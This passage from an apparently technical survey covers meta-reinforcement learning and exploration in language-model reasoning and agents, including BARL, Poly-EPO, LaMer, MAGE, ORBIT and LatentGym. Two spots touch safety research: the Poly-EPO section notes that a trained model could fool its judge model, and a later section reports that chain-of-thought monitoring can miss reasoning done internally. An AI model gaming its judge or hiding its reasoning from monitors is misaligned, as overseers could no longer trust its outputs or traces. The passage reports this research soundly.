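The bound on the fixed policy is also too low. It assumes that the agent descends the tree once, but a policy without memory can also return to the root. If it turns left or right at random and returns after every failure, it finds the reward within four descents of the small tree 68 per cent of the time. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, it succeeds within 1,024 descents 63 per cent of the time. The adaptive policy always succeeds, which is better, but not exponentially better. This agrees with Ghosh and colleagues, who found that the best policy without memory is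 generally random.

For reasoning, the more serious problem is that the environment in the proof checks every leaf without penalty. At test time, nobody rewards a model for each answer it considers. It has to submit one answer, and if it learned nothing by considering the alternatives, its chance of being right in the four-leaf example is still 1/4.

A model can partly replace the missing reward by checking its own attempts. Suppose it tries the candidates in random order and submits the first one that passes its check, and the check passes the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The model is then right 77 per cent of the time with four candidates and less than 1 per cent of the time with 1,024. If the check passes only one wrong answer in a thousand, the model is right 56 per cent of the time with 1,024 candidates. Searching longer is worthwhile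 only if the check rarely passes wrong answers, which fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that extra tokens helped with Countdown equations and hardly at all with long multiplication.

Checking works because the model learns something new from its own calculations. If it substitutes $x=3$ into an equation and gets 14 on one side and 15 on the other, it can rule out $x=3$, just as the agent in the tree rules out a leaf. The problem already implied this result, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it, but a model that can't do the whole calculation in one step does. BARL relies on these checks at test time. The trainer calculates the weights from the true rewards, but the model has to learn to recognise from its own text when an approach has failed.

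### How close ordinary training already is

*Beyond Markovian* contrasts BARL with "Markovian" reinforcement learning, in which the policy depends only on the current state. But a language model's state includes its whole trace, including failed attempts, so it already has the memory that Ghosh and colleagues' best policy needs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and note that the trace still lacks rewards. Rewards are missing at test time under any training method, so models trained with BARL and GRPO have the same information when they answer a new problem.

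Ordinary outcome-reward training is also a form of meta-reinforcement learning, equivalent to Beck and colleagues' objective with reward only for the last episode, here the final answer. The model can try a wrong approach first without losing reward, provided it still reaches the right answer within the token limit. Training therefore favours exploration inside the trace whenever it makes the final answer more accurate.

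A network trained with RL² on bandits can't memorise which arm is best, because every bandit looks the same before the first pull. But the text of a mathematics problem identifies it, so a model that sees the same problem often enough can memorise the answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy which never backtracks can be optimal under ordinary training. They also demonstrate the danger of memorisation by running GRPO for several passes over the same problems with a limit of 32 tokens. The model learned to skip its reasoning and write only an answer. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did badly on new problems.

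This shows that memorising can satisfy the objective, though the 32-token limit left little room for any other strategy. If every training problem were new, the model would have nothing to recall, and Ortega and colleagues' argument would apply. Outcome reward alone would then favour the best way of reasoning under uncertainty, including backtracking where it helps. MRT mainly changes how early the model gets credit for progress, while BARL changes what earns credit and should help most when the trainer has to reuse a small set of problems.

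A trainer could test this with existing methods by spreading a fixed number of traces over 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 different problems, once with GRPO and once with BARL. If BARL's advantage comes from discouraging memorisation, the advantage should shrink as the number of problems grows. If it stays the same, the model must be learning something from averaging over candidates that it doesn't learn from outcome reward.

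### Exploring across answers: Poly-EPO

BARL tries to put several strategies into one trace. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, train a model to spread its strategies over separate answers to the same problem. The trainer samples several answers, and a second language model sorts them into clusters by the strategy they use. For a set of $n$ answers, the score is

$$f=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\Big)\times\frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n},$$

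where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. The trainer scores every possible set of $n$ answers from the sample. Each answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average of all sets.

Suppose three answers are right and use the same method, while a fourth is wrong and uses a different one. In sets of three, the three right answers together score $1\times\frac13=0.33$, and any set that includes the wrong answer scores $\frac23\times\frac23=0.44$. The wrong answer therefore gets a credit of +0.028, and each right answer gets −0.009. GRPO would make the wrong answer less likely, but Poly-EPO makes it slightly more likely because an unfamiliar method may succeed on another problem.

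Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six sets of competition and other hard problems. They measured the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. Poly-EPO's advantage grew with $k$, to as much as 20 per cent. The model trained with GRPO fell behind the original model at about 32 answers each. Adding a diversity bonus to each answer's own reward did not prevent this. On polynomial equations and long multiplication, which allow endless correct strategies, GRPO soon settled on one strategy per problem, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many.

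The model generates its answers independently, so it can't use one failed answer to improve another. This kind of exploration, which involves no updating of beliefs, helps most when something outside the model can pick the right answer. Orney and colleagues mention Lean, a program that checks proofs and so supplies the reward that the search-tree theorem assumed was freely available at each leaf. When the model had to choose an answer by majority vote instead, Poly-EPO still did as well as the other methods or better, so its extra variety wasn't just noise. The method depends on the second model's judgement, and Orney and colleagues warn that the model being trained could learn to fool it, for example by making the same strategy look like a new one.

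### Search that never reaches the page

All these methods except Poly-EPO locate exploration in the written trace, but a model may do part of its searching in the many layers of computation it runs before writing each token. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning. Models did better at this when their base model, which has only learned to predict text, had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture also helped. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of the link with perplexity.

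In Bayes-adaptive terms, a stronger base model may start the trace with a sharper belief about the answer and so backtrack less in writing. It may also drop a candidate without any sign in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from text that rationalises an answer it has already computed internally. A line such as "that fails, so let me try another approach" could be either kind.

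This affects the explanation more than the training signals. BARL and MRT both interrupt the model and measure how likely it is to answer correctly, so they can detect progress even if the text doesn't describe it. But a rise in that probability during a 128-token step doesn't show that the words in the step caused it. The 32-token experiment suggests that written reasoning helped a model of 1.5 billion parameters solve problems, since training it to answer without reasoning hurt its performance on new ones. OpenAI's result gives a reason to doubt that written reasoning helps the strongest models of late 2026 as much.

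Researchers could test this directly by editing traces in which a model tries a candidate, finds that it fails and moves on. They would delete the failed attempt and sample many continuations from that point. If the model relied on the written failure to rule the candidate out, it should return to that candidate much more often after the deletion. If the rate barely changes, the model had ruled the candidate out internally, and counting attempts in the text would miss much of its search.

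## Language agents trained over repeated attempts, 2025 and 2026

An agent that plays a game or shops on a website learns the outcome of each attempt and can often try again, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem has to judge its own attempts until it submits an answer. RL² assumed repeated attempts with feedback in 2016, so language agents suit meta-reinforcement learning better than reasoning traces do. From late 2025, several groups trained language models on whole trials, as in RL².

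Before that, the usual approach was to leave the weights alone and change the prompt. In Reflexion (2023), the model writes a reflection after a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Small models gain little from this. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tested it with Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them permanently stuck. The success rate rose from 6.4 per cent on the first attempt to 12.1 per cent within three attempts. With three fresh attempts and no reflections, it rose from 6.8 to 12.9 per cent.

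### LaMer: three attempts and a reflection after each failure

Jiang and colleagues' own method, LaMer, trains the model to write useful reflections and to act on them. One trial goes as follows:

1. The agent plays one episode of a task.
2. If it succeeds, the trial ends. If it fails, it reviews what it did and writes an improved plan.
3. The task restarts from the same initial state, with the earlier attempt and the reflection in the prompt.
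4. The trial ends after three episodes at most.

For an action at step $t$ of episode $n$, training uses the return

$$G^{(n)}_t = g^{(n)}_t+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g^{(m)}_0,$$

where $g^{(n)}_t$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of its own episode, $g^{(m)}_0$ is the whole reward of a later episode, and $\gamma$ is the cross-episode discount, normally 0.6. A clumsy first attempt can therefore earn credit if it leads to a success on the second. The reflections earn credit too, from the episodes that follow them.

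Jiang and colleagues used GiGPO for the outer loop. This 2025 algorithm compares whole attempts, as GRPO does, and also compares different actions taken in the same state. Their strongest baseline was GiGPO on single episodes. Both methods had the same budget of 24 episodes per task for each update, which the baseline used for 24 independent episodes and LaMer used for eight trials of up to three episodes.

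The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. In MineSweeper, the agent clears a 6-by-6 board with three hidden mines. In Webshop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

| Task | Method | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
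| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer leads by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two gains.) When it retried, the GiGPO agent solved only 4 to 7 per cent of the tasks it had first failed, because it mostly did the same thing again. LaMer solved 23 per cent of the tasks it had first failed on Sokoban, 54 per cent on MineSweeper and 66 per cent on Webshop.

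The comparison is a little unfair, since the GiGPO agent started every attempt with no memory of the previous one. When Jiang and colleagues gave the agent its earlier attempts and reflections, it reached 47.9 per cent on Sokoban, 60.4 on MineSweeper and 74.0 on Webshop. LaMer's lead over this agent shrinks to 8.0 points on Sokoban and 14.0 on MineSweeper, but grows to 15.1 on Webshop, where the memory made the GiGPO agent slightly worse.

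LaMer scored 7.9 points lower than GiGPO on the first attempt at MineSweeper and 5.6 points lower on Webshop, so GiGPO, the ordinary method, would be better for those tasks if the agent gets only one try. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model instead, LaMer beat GiGPO on the first attempt at both Sokoban and MineSweeper.

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text. They trained on four kinds of chore and held out two: cooling an object before putting it away, and putting away two objects. LaMer succeeded on 81.0 per cent of the cooling chores and 50.2 per cent of the two-object chores, against 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. This is transfer to similar tasks, since the new chores take place in the same kind of house with much the same actions, and cooling a cup is not very different from heating one.

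LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because the second episode of a trial can't start until the first has finished, while independent episodes can run in parallel.

### What exploitation means when success ends the trial

A LaMer trial ends when the agent first succeeds, so exploitation means using the evidence from earlier failures to reach that success, rather than continuing to pull a good arm as a bandit player does.

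This changes what the discount does. In the two-armed example from earlier, arm A always pays 0.6 and arm B either always pays 1 or always pays 0. If every episode counts and the trial runs to its end, trying B first in a trial of two episodes earns $0.5+0.8\gamma$ on average, and staying with A earns $0.6+0.6\gamma$. Exploring first therefore pays only above the earlier threshold of $\gamma=0.5$. With three episodes, the condition is

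$$0.5+0.8(\gamma+\gamma^2) > 0.6(1+\gamma+\gamma^2),$$

which holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.37. At LaMer's setting of 0.6, trying B first earns 1.27 and staying with A earns 1.18.

If the first success instead ends the trial, as in LaMer, and the payoffs are chances of success, then arm A works 60 per cent of the time on each try and arm B works either always or never. Three tries of A succeed at least once with probability $1-0.4^3=0.936$, while one try of B followed by two of A succeeds with probability 0.92. B is the worse choice at any discount and at any point in the trial, because the trial ends as soon as the agent learns that B works.

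But this assumes that a second try of A is independent of the first. In Sokoban the same moves from the same start always give the same result, so a plan that failed once will fail again. If plan A works on 60 per cent of puzzles, an agent that sticks with it never gets past 60 per cent. An agent that switches to B after a failure reaches 80 per cent without doing worse on the first attempt. Much of LaMer's gain could come from switching plans in this way. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, who measured variety by sampling many attempts at the same task. Ordinary training made the attempts much more alike, while LaMer kept more of the base model's variety.

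Giving up some success on the first attempt is a different matter, and here the discount sets the price. A success counts 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Write $P_k$ for the share of tasks solved within $k$ attempts. Leaving aside the discount within episodes, LaMer maximises

$$P_1+0.6(P_2-P_1)+0.36(P_3-P_2)=0.4P_1+0.24P_2+0.36P_3.$$

By this measure, losing a point on the first attempt ($P_1$) is worthwhile if $P_2$ and $P_3$ each rise by more than two thirds of a point. On MineSweeper, LaMer's $P_1$ was 7.9 points lower than GiGPO's, but its $P_2$ was 11.5 points higher and its $P_3$ was 19.3 points higher, so it scored 60.4 to GiGPO's 53.8.

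As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the objective becomes $P_3$ alone, which Jiang and colleagues report as their main result. The best discount factor for $P_3$ was 0.9 on MineSweeper but about 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop, even though a value near 1 matches that metric most closely. The lower value probably helps on those two tasks because it makes learning easier. A reward that arrives two episodes later is a noisy signal for an early action, and a model that can't yet solve the task on its first attempt has few later successes to learn from.

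### Reflection as the inner loop

Within a trial, LaMer adapts only through the text in its prompt. To see which text mattered, Jiang and colleagues trained agents with three kinds of memory carried between episodes. The table gives success rates within three attempts.

| Memory of earlier episodes | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
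| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (the default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Agents given only their reflections did best on all three tasks, so the main results understate what LaMer can do. On Sokoban, an agent given only the record of its attempts did worse than the GiGPO agent with no memory, despite training over several episodes. Kwon and colleagues found that models tend to copy the attempts in their context, including bad ones. This may explain why the record worked less well than reflections, which leave out most of what a model could copy.

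In MineSweeper, a reflection with faulty reasoning can still help if it sends the agent to a part of the board it hasn't tried. In one example from the paper, the trained agent recommends a cell because it touches no revealed cell, then cites the number in a revealed cell next to the recommended one.

### MAGE: rewarding improvement

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept LaMer's three episodes and reflections but changed the reward. An episode earns the difference between its result and the result of the episode before:

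$$\mathcal R_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad R(\tau_0)=0.$$

Added up over the trial, the differences cancel and leave the result of the last episode. Yang and colleagues accordingly describe MAGE as a method that optimises the final episode, much as E-RL² does when all the earlier episodes go unrewarded. The cancellation works only without a discount, though, and MAGE uses a cross-episode discount of 0.6. With ordinary discounting, three episodes give

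$$R_1+0.6(R_2-R_1)+0.36(R_3-R_2)=0.4R_1+0.24R_2+0.36R_3,$$

so the first episode counts slightly more than the last.

The paper's formula gives a third answer. It defines an episode's return as that episode's reward plus the discounted returns of all later episodes, which already include the rewards of the episodes after them. The first episode's return therefore counts the improvement in the third episode twice. The table shows how much each episode's result counts towards the return of an action at the start of the trial.

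| Rule, for three episodes | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward, discounted at 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Improvement, no discount | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Improvement, discounted at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Improvement, formula as printed | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.72 |

If the training code follows the printed formula, an agent's opening moves get more reward when it loses the second episode than when it wins it, which wouldn't happen with an ordinary discount. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the opening moves get 0.44 if the agent loses twice and then wins, but 0.2 if it loses once and then wins twice.

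LaMer's objective also uses the weights 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, applying them to the share of tasks solved so far. If a success ends the trial, the two rewards rank outcomes identically, apart from small penalties that MAGE adds for long or invalid answers. Rewarding improvement can make a difference only when play continues after a success, as in a series of games against one opponent.

In MAGE's most distinctive experiments, the agent plays noughts and crosses or a simple form of poker against an opponent drawn from a pool, without being told which one. It has to learn the opponent's habits in one game and use that knowledge in the next. Because beating a player who moves at random proves little, Yang and colleagues compare an agent's results only with results against the same kind of opponent. With that rule, MAGE beat a search program in 67.2 per cent of games of noughts and crosses, compared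 with 54.7 per cent without it. LaMer won 60.2 per cent and GiGPO 41.4 per cent. The poker results are less informative, because an untrained model using Reflexion already scored 64.8 per cent and the highest possible score was 65.6 per cent.

MAGE had the best score on all three single-player tasks, but LaMer scored lower than Jiang and colleagues had reported.

| Method | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Webshop |
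|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

In MAGE's results, LaMer trails GiGPO, the single-episode method, on Sokoban and Webshop, where it had led by 11.8 and 13.9 points in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Both teams started from Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues let the model use its long reasoning mode, which Jiang and colleagues had switched off. GiGPO scored 71.9 per cent on Sokoban in Yang and colleagues' tests, compared with 44.1 in the earlier ones. A model that plans better within one attempt may leave less for a second attempt to fix. Yang and colleagues also allowed more attempts, up to five on Webshop and ten on ALFWorld. Chance may also play a part, because every score in MAGE's results is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 test tasks, and LaMer would then trail by four tasks on Sokoban.

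The larger discrepancy is on Webshop. Yang and colleagues report that a LaMer-style reward improved success by only about 0.8 points over the course of a trial, while Jiang and colleagues saw a rise of 21.3 points. Each team ran the other's method itself, and neither comparison is conclusive. Training over several attempts can probably help a lot, but its advantage over a strong single-episode agent seems to depend on details that neither paper isolates.

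### ORBIT: counting every success

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, returned to a design closer to RL² with their method, ORBIT. Every trial has three episodes, and the reward is the undiscounted number that succeed. An agent that solves a maze on its first attempt can still get reward from the next two, so it benefits from remembering the route. ORBIT also has no separate reflection step. The model receives the full record of the trial and reasons before each move.

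Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on five games (rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack). They tested them on two others, a maze in which the agent sees only the neighbouring squares and Mastermind, in which it has to work out a hidden code from feedback on its guesses. The table gives the success rate of the 8-billion-parameter model in the third episode.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
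|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single episodes | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A 14-billion-parameter model trained with ORBIT matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average across the two games. Larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first, where the largest sometimes did worse. This is what one would expect from a model that uses its first attempt to gather information.

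Lin and colleagues measured exploration directly by counting how many new squares the agent visited in its second maze run after failing the first. The untrained model visited 1.64, the one trained on single episodes 4.11, and ORBIT 4.69, so most of the increase came from single-episode training. ORBIT's lead is much larger on Mastermind, probably because an episode there allows only three guesses. An agent that combines the clues from all three episodes has nine guesses to find the code, while an agent that starts over each time has three. ORBIT's clearest gain is therefore in using evidence, and the maze result suggests a smaller gain in exploration.

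The trials could not be longer because the whole record had to fit into a context of 32,768 tokens.

### Seq@K: why a retry with feedback is a different measure

In most papers on language models, pass@k counts independent attempts, but LaMer's paper uses the same label for attempts that depend on earlier ones. Yen, Yang and colleagues named this second measure Seq@K in their October 2026 paper, *Seq@K*. Both measures count a task as solved if any attempt passes. The model is given only the problem on each pass@k attempt, while Seq@K also gives it its failed attempts and some feedback on them. Seq@K stops at the first success.

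On a question with four equally plausible answers, a model that guesses at random each time has a 58 per cent chance of being right at least once in three tries (pass@3). A model that is told when a guess is wrong and rules that answer out has a 75 per cent chance, and one that repeats its first guess has a 25 per cent chance. All three have the same 25 per cent chance on a single attempt. The model that guesses at random therefore scores well on pass@K without learning from its failures.

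Yen and colleagues tested 16 models on seven benchmarks of coding, instruction following, medical advice and other tasks. With five attempts, scores from fresh retries and scores from retries with feedback ranked the models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.68, mainly because both include the first attempt. The gains from attempts two to five had a correlation of −0.08, so a model's gain from fresh retries is almost no help in predicting its gain from feedback.

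Choosing a model by pass@5 can lead to a poor choice if the model will be used with feedback. On HumanEval Pro, a coding benchmark, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart on pass@5 and 51.7 points apart on Seq@5. Someone who picked a model by pass@5 on ten tasks, then used it with feedback on failed tests, would get 70.8 per cent success on new tasks. Picking by Seq@3 would give 96.8 per cent at lower cost. On an instruction-following benchmark, the gap was larger on pass@5, at 33.3 points, than on Seq@5, at 6.7.

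Agents sometimes make little use of feedback. Of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs, 48 per cent were exact copies of the program that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted a failed program unchanged. In a larger sample, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 842 revisions and found that 22 per cent addressed none of the feedback. Revisions that fixed everything in the feedback could still fail because they broke something that had worked before.

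The kind of feedback matters as much as the model. On a benchmark of specialist knowledge, a model told only that it had failed repaired 34.4 per cent of the requirements it had missed, compared with 36.5 per cent for independent retries. Criticism from a model that could see the marking scheme raised this to 73.8 per cent. On code, though, telling Sonnet only that it had failed gave a gain of 17 to 26 points over independent retries, since it could find the bug by itself. LaMer's agents are in between, because they are told only that they failed but have also seen what each of their moves did.

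Yen and colleagues also found that replacing the earlier attempts with a summary usually hurt performance or made no difference. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, it lowered success by 14.4 points. In LaMer, by contrast, memory that held only reflections worked best. One likely reason is that LaMer trained its reflections on the reward that followed them, so the model learned what to keep, while Yen and colleagues did not train their summaries this way. The tasks also differ, since a medical answer has to meet a list of separate requirements and a summary can easily omit one.

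### Keeping variety through training

An agent can also get better at retrying by making its attempts less alike, without learning from any feedback. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found a simple way to do this for agents that work in a computer terminal. Such agents usually start with supervised fine-tuning on recorded sessions, which contain an expert's commands and the terminal's output. Standard practice is to train the model to predict only the commands. Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict the output as well, although it never has to write terminal output itself. They then put this model and the standard one through the same reinforcement learning.

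The two versions scored about the same before reinforcement learning and differed afterwards. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict output solved 27.0 per cent of tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 23.6 per cent for the standard version. It did slightly worse on a single attempt, at 11.0 per cent against 12.3. The 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict output beat its standard version by 1.6 points on one attempt and 1.1 points on 16. Each 16-attempt score has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so that 1.1-point lead could easily be chance.

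Zhang and colleagues think that a model that can predict what a command will do keeps more alternatives open during reinforcement learning. Its choices stayed more varied, especially in details of commands such as file paths and options. Extra randomness doesn't explain the gain, because raising the sampling temperature of the standard 4-billion-parameter model to match that variety changed its scores by at most 0.7 points. The 16 attempts in this test are independent, so the result is about pass@k. Nobody has reported whether a model trained this way is also a better starting point for LaMer, where predicting the result of an action should help an agent judge which action would teach it something.

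### Learning from a teacher's feedback

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, turned mathematics problems into dialogues between a teacher model that knows the answer and a student model that doesn't. The student tries, the teacher comments, and the student tries again, for up to four turns. Only the student is trained, and it is rewarded only for a correct solution. Each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.7.

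Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 olympiad problems through dialogues with a teacher. They compared it with a version trained on single answers, which got groups of answers four times as large to equalize computation. The two did about equally well on the first turn, but the gap widened steadily over ten turns, more than twice the length of the training dialogues. The skill carried over from mathematics to programming, where the teacher's comments were based on test results, and from programming to mathematics. A stronger teacher made little difference during training but helped a lot at test time.

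The teacher knows the answer, so a student could do well by getting the teacher to reveal it. Cook and colleagues rule this out in one test, the *Lost-in-Conversation* benchmark, in which a simulated user states a problem bit by bit and never comments on the answers. On its mathematics problems, the student trained in dialogue scored 69.9 per cent, the one trained on single answers 63.7 and the original model 62.7. When given the whole problem at the start, all three scored within about two points of one another.

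The student rarely learned to ask questions on its own, partly because of the discount. Spending a turn on a question raises the expected return only if it multiplies the chance of a correct answer by more than $1/0.7$, or about 1.43, and a model that asks poor questions won't achieve that. Cook and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on dialogues into which they had inserted useful questions, written with access to the teacher's answer. The student kept asking questions during reinforcement learning, and was over five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete. Norman and Clune described the same obstacle, in which exploring doesn't increase reward until the agent is good at using what it finds. The fine-tuning addresses this by starting the agent past that point.

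### From one task to a family of tasks

LaMer, MAGE and ORBIT all let the agent retry the same task. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, object that many real tasks happen only once. They trained one model to read another's attempts at a batch of tasks and write general instructions for future tasks of the same type. Their experiments used ALFWorld, with the same held-out chores as LaMer, and a set of small grid games. The trained model's instructions worked better than an untrained model's on most of the held-out task types. However, the training reward came from rerunning the old batch with the new instructions, so training never directly tested whether the instructions helped on new tasks. *RubricEM* (2026) is designed for both repeated and related tasks. It stores reflections that a judge model approves and retrieves them when the same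 question or a related one comes up.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of games for studying this in a controlled way. The agent plays ten games in a row that share a hidden regularity. In one version it has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, and the number is always one of the same three. An alert player notices this after a few games and tries those three first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often started each game by halving the range again instead. In one case, Gemini wrote that all nine earlier numbers had been at the low end of the range, then still opened with the midpoint.

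Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the total reward of the ten games and compared it with a version trained on single games. The table gives the total reward, which has a maximum of roughly ten.

| Game | Untrained | Single games | Whole sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 |
| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 |
| Word ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
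| Secretary problem | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 |

Training on sequences gave better results on every game, by 39 per cent on average. To find out why, Mittal and colleagues had one agent play the first few games and another take over with the full record. An agent is the better explorer if its record helps the second agent more, and the better exploiter if it does better when given the same record. In number guessing, the agent trained on sequences raised the reward in later games by 13 to 30 per cent when it took over and by 1 to 17 per cent when it played first. Exploring matters little in this game, because every number the agent finds adds to its evidence, whether or not it was looking for a pattern. The balance differed in other games.

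More detailed feedback between games made training less effective. When Mittal and colleagues revealed the right answer after every game in training, the model lost about half a point of reward once it no longer received the answers. Models trained with only "success" or "failure" as feedback kept their scores.

The gains were much smaller on games the model had not trained on. Mittal and colleagues trained a model on three games, tested it on a fourth, and compared it with a model trained on all four.

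| Game tested | Untrained | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary problem | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games brought between 2 and 25 per cent of the improvement that came from including the game itself.
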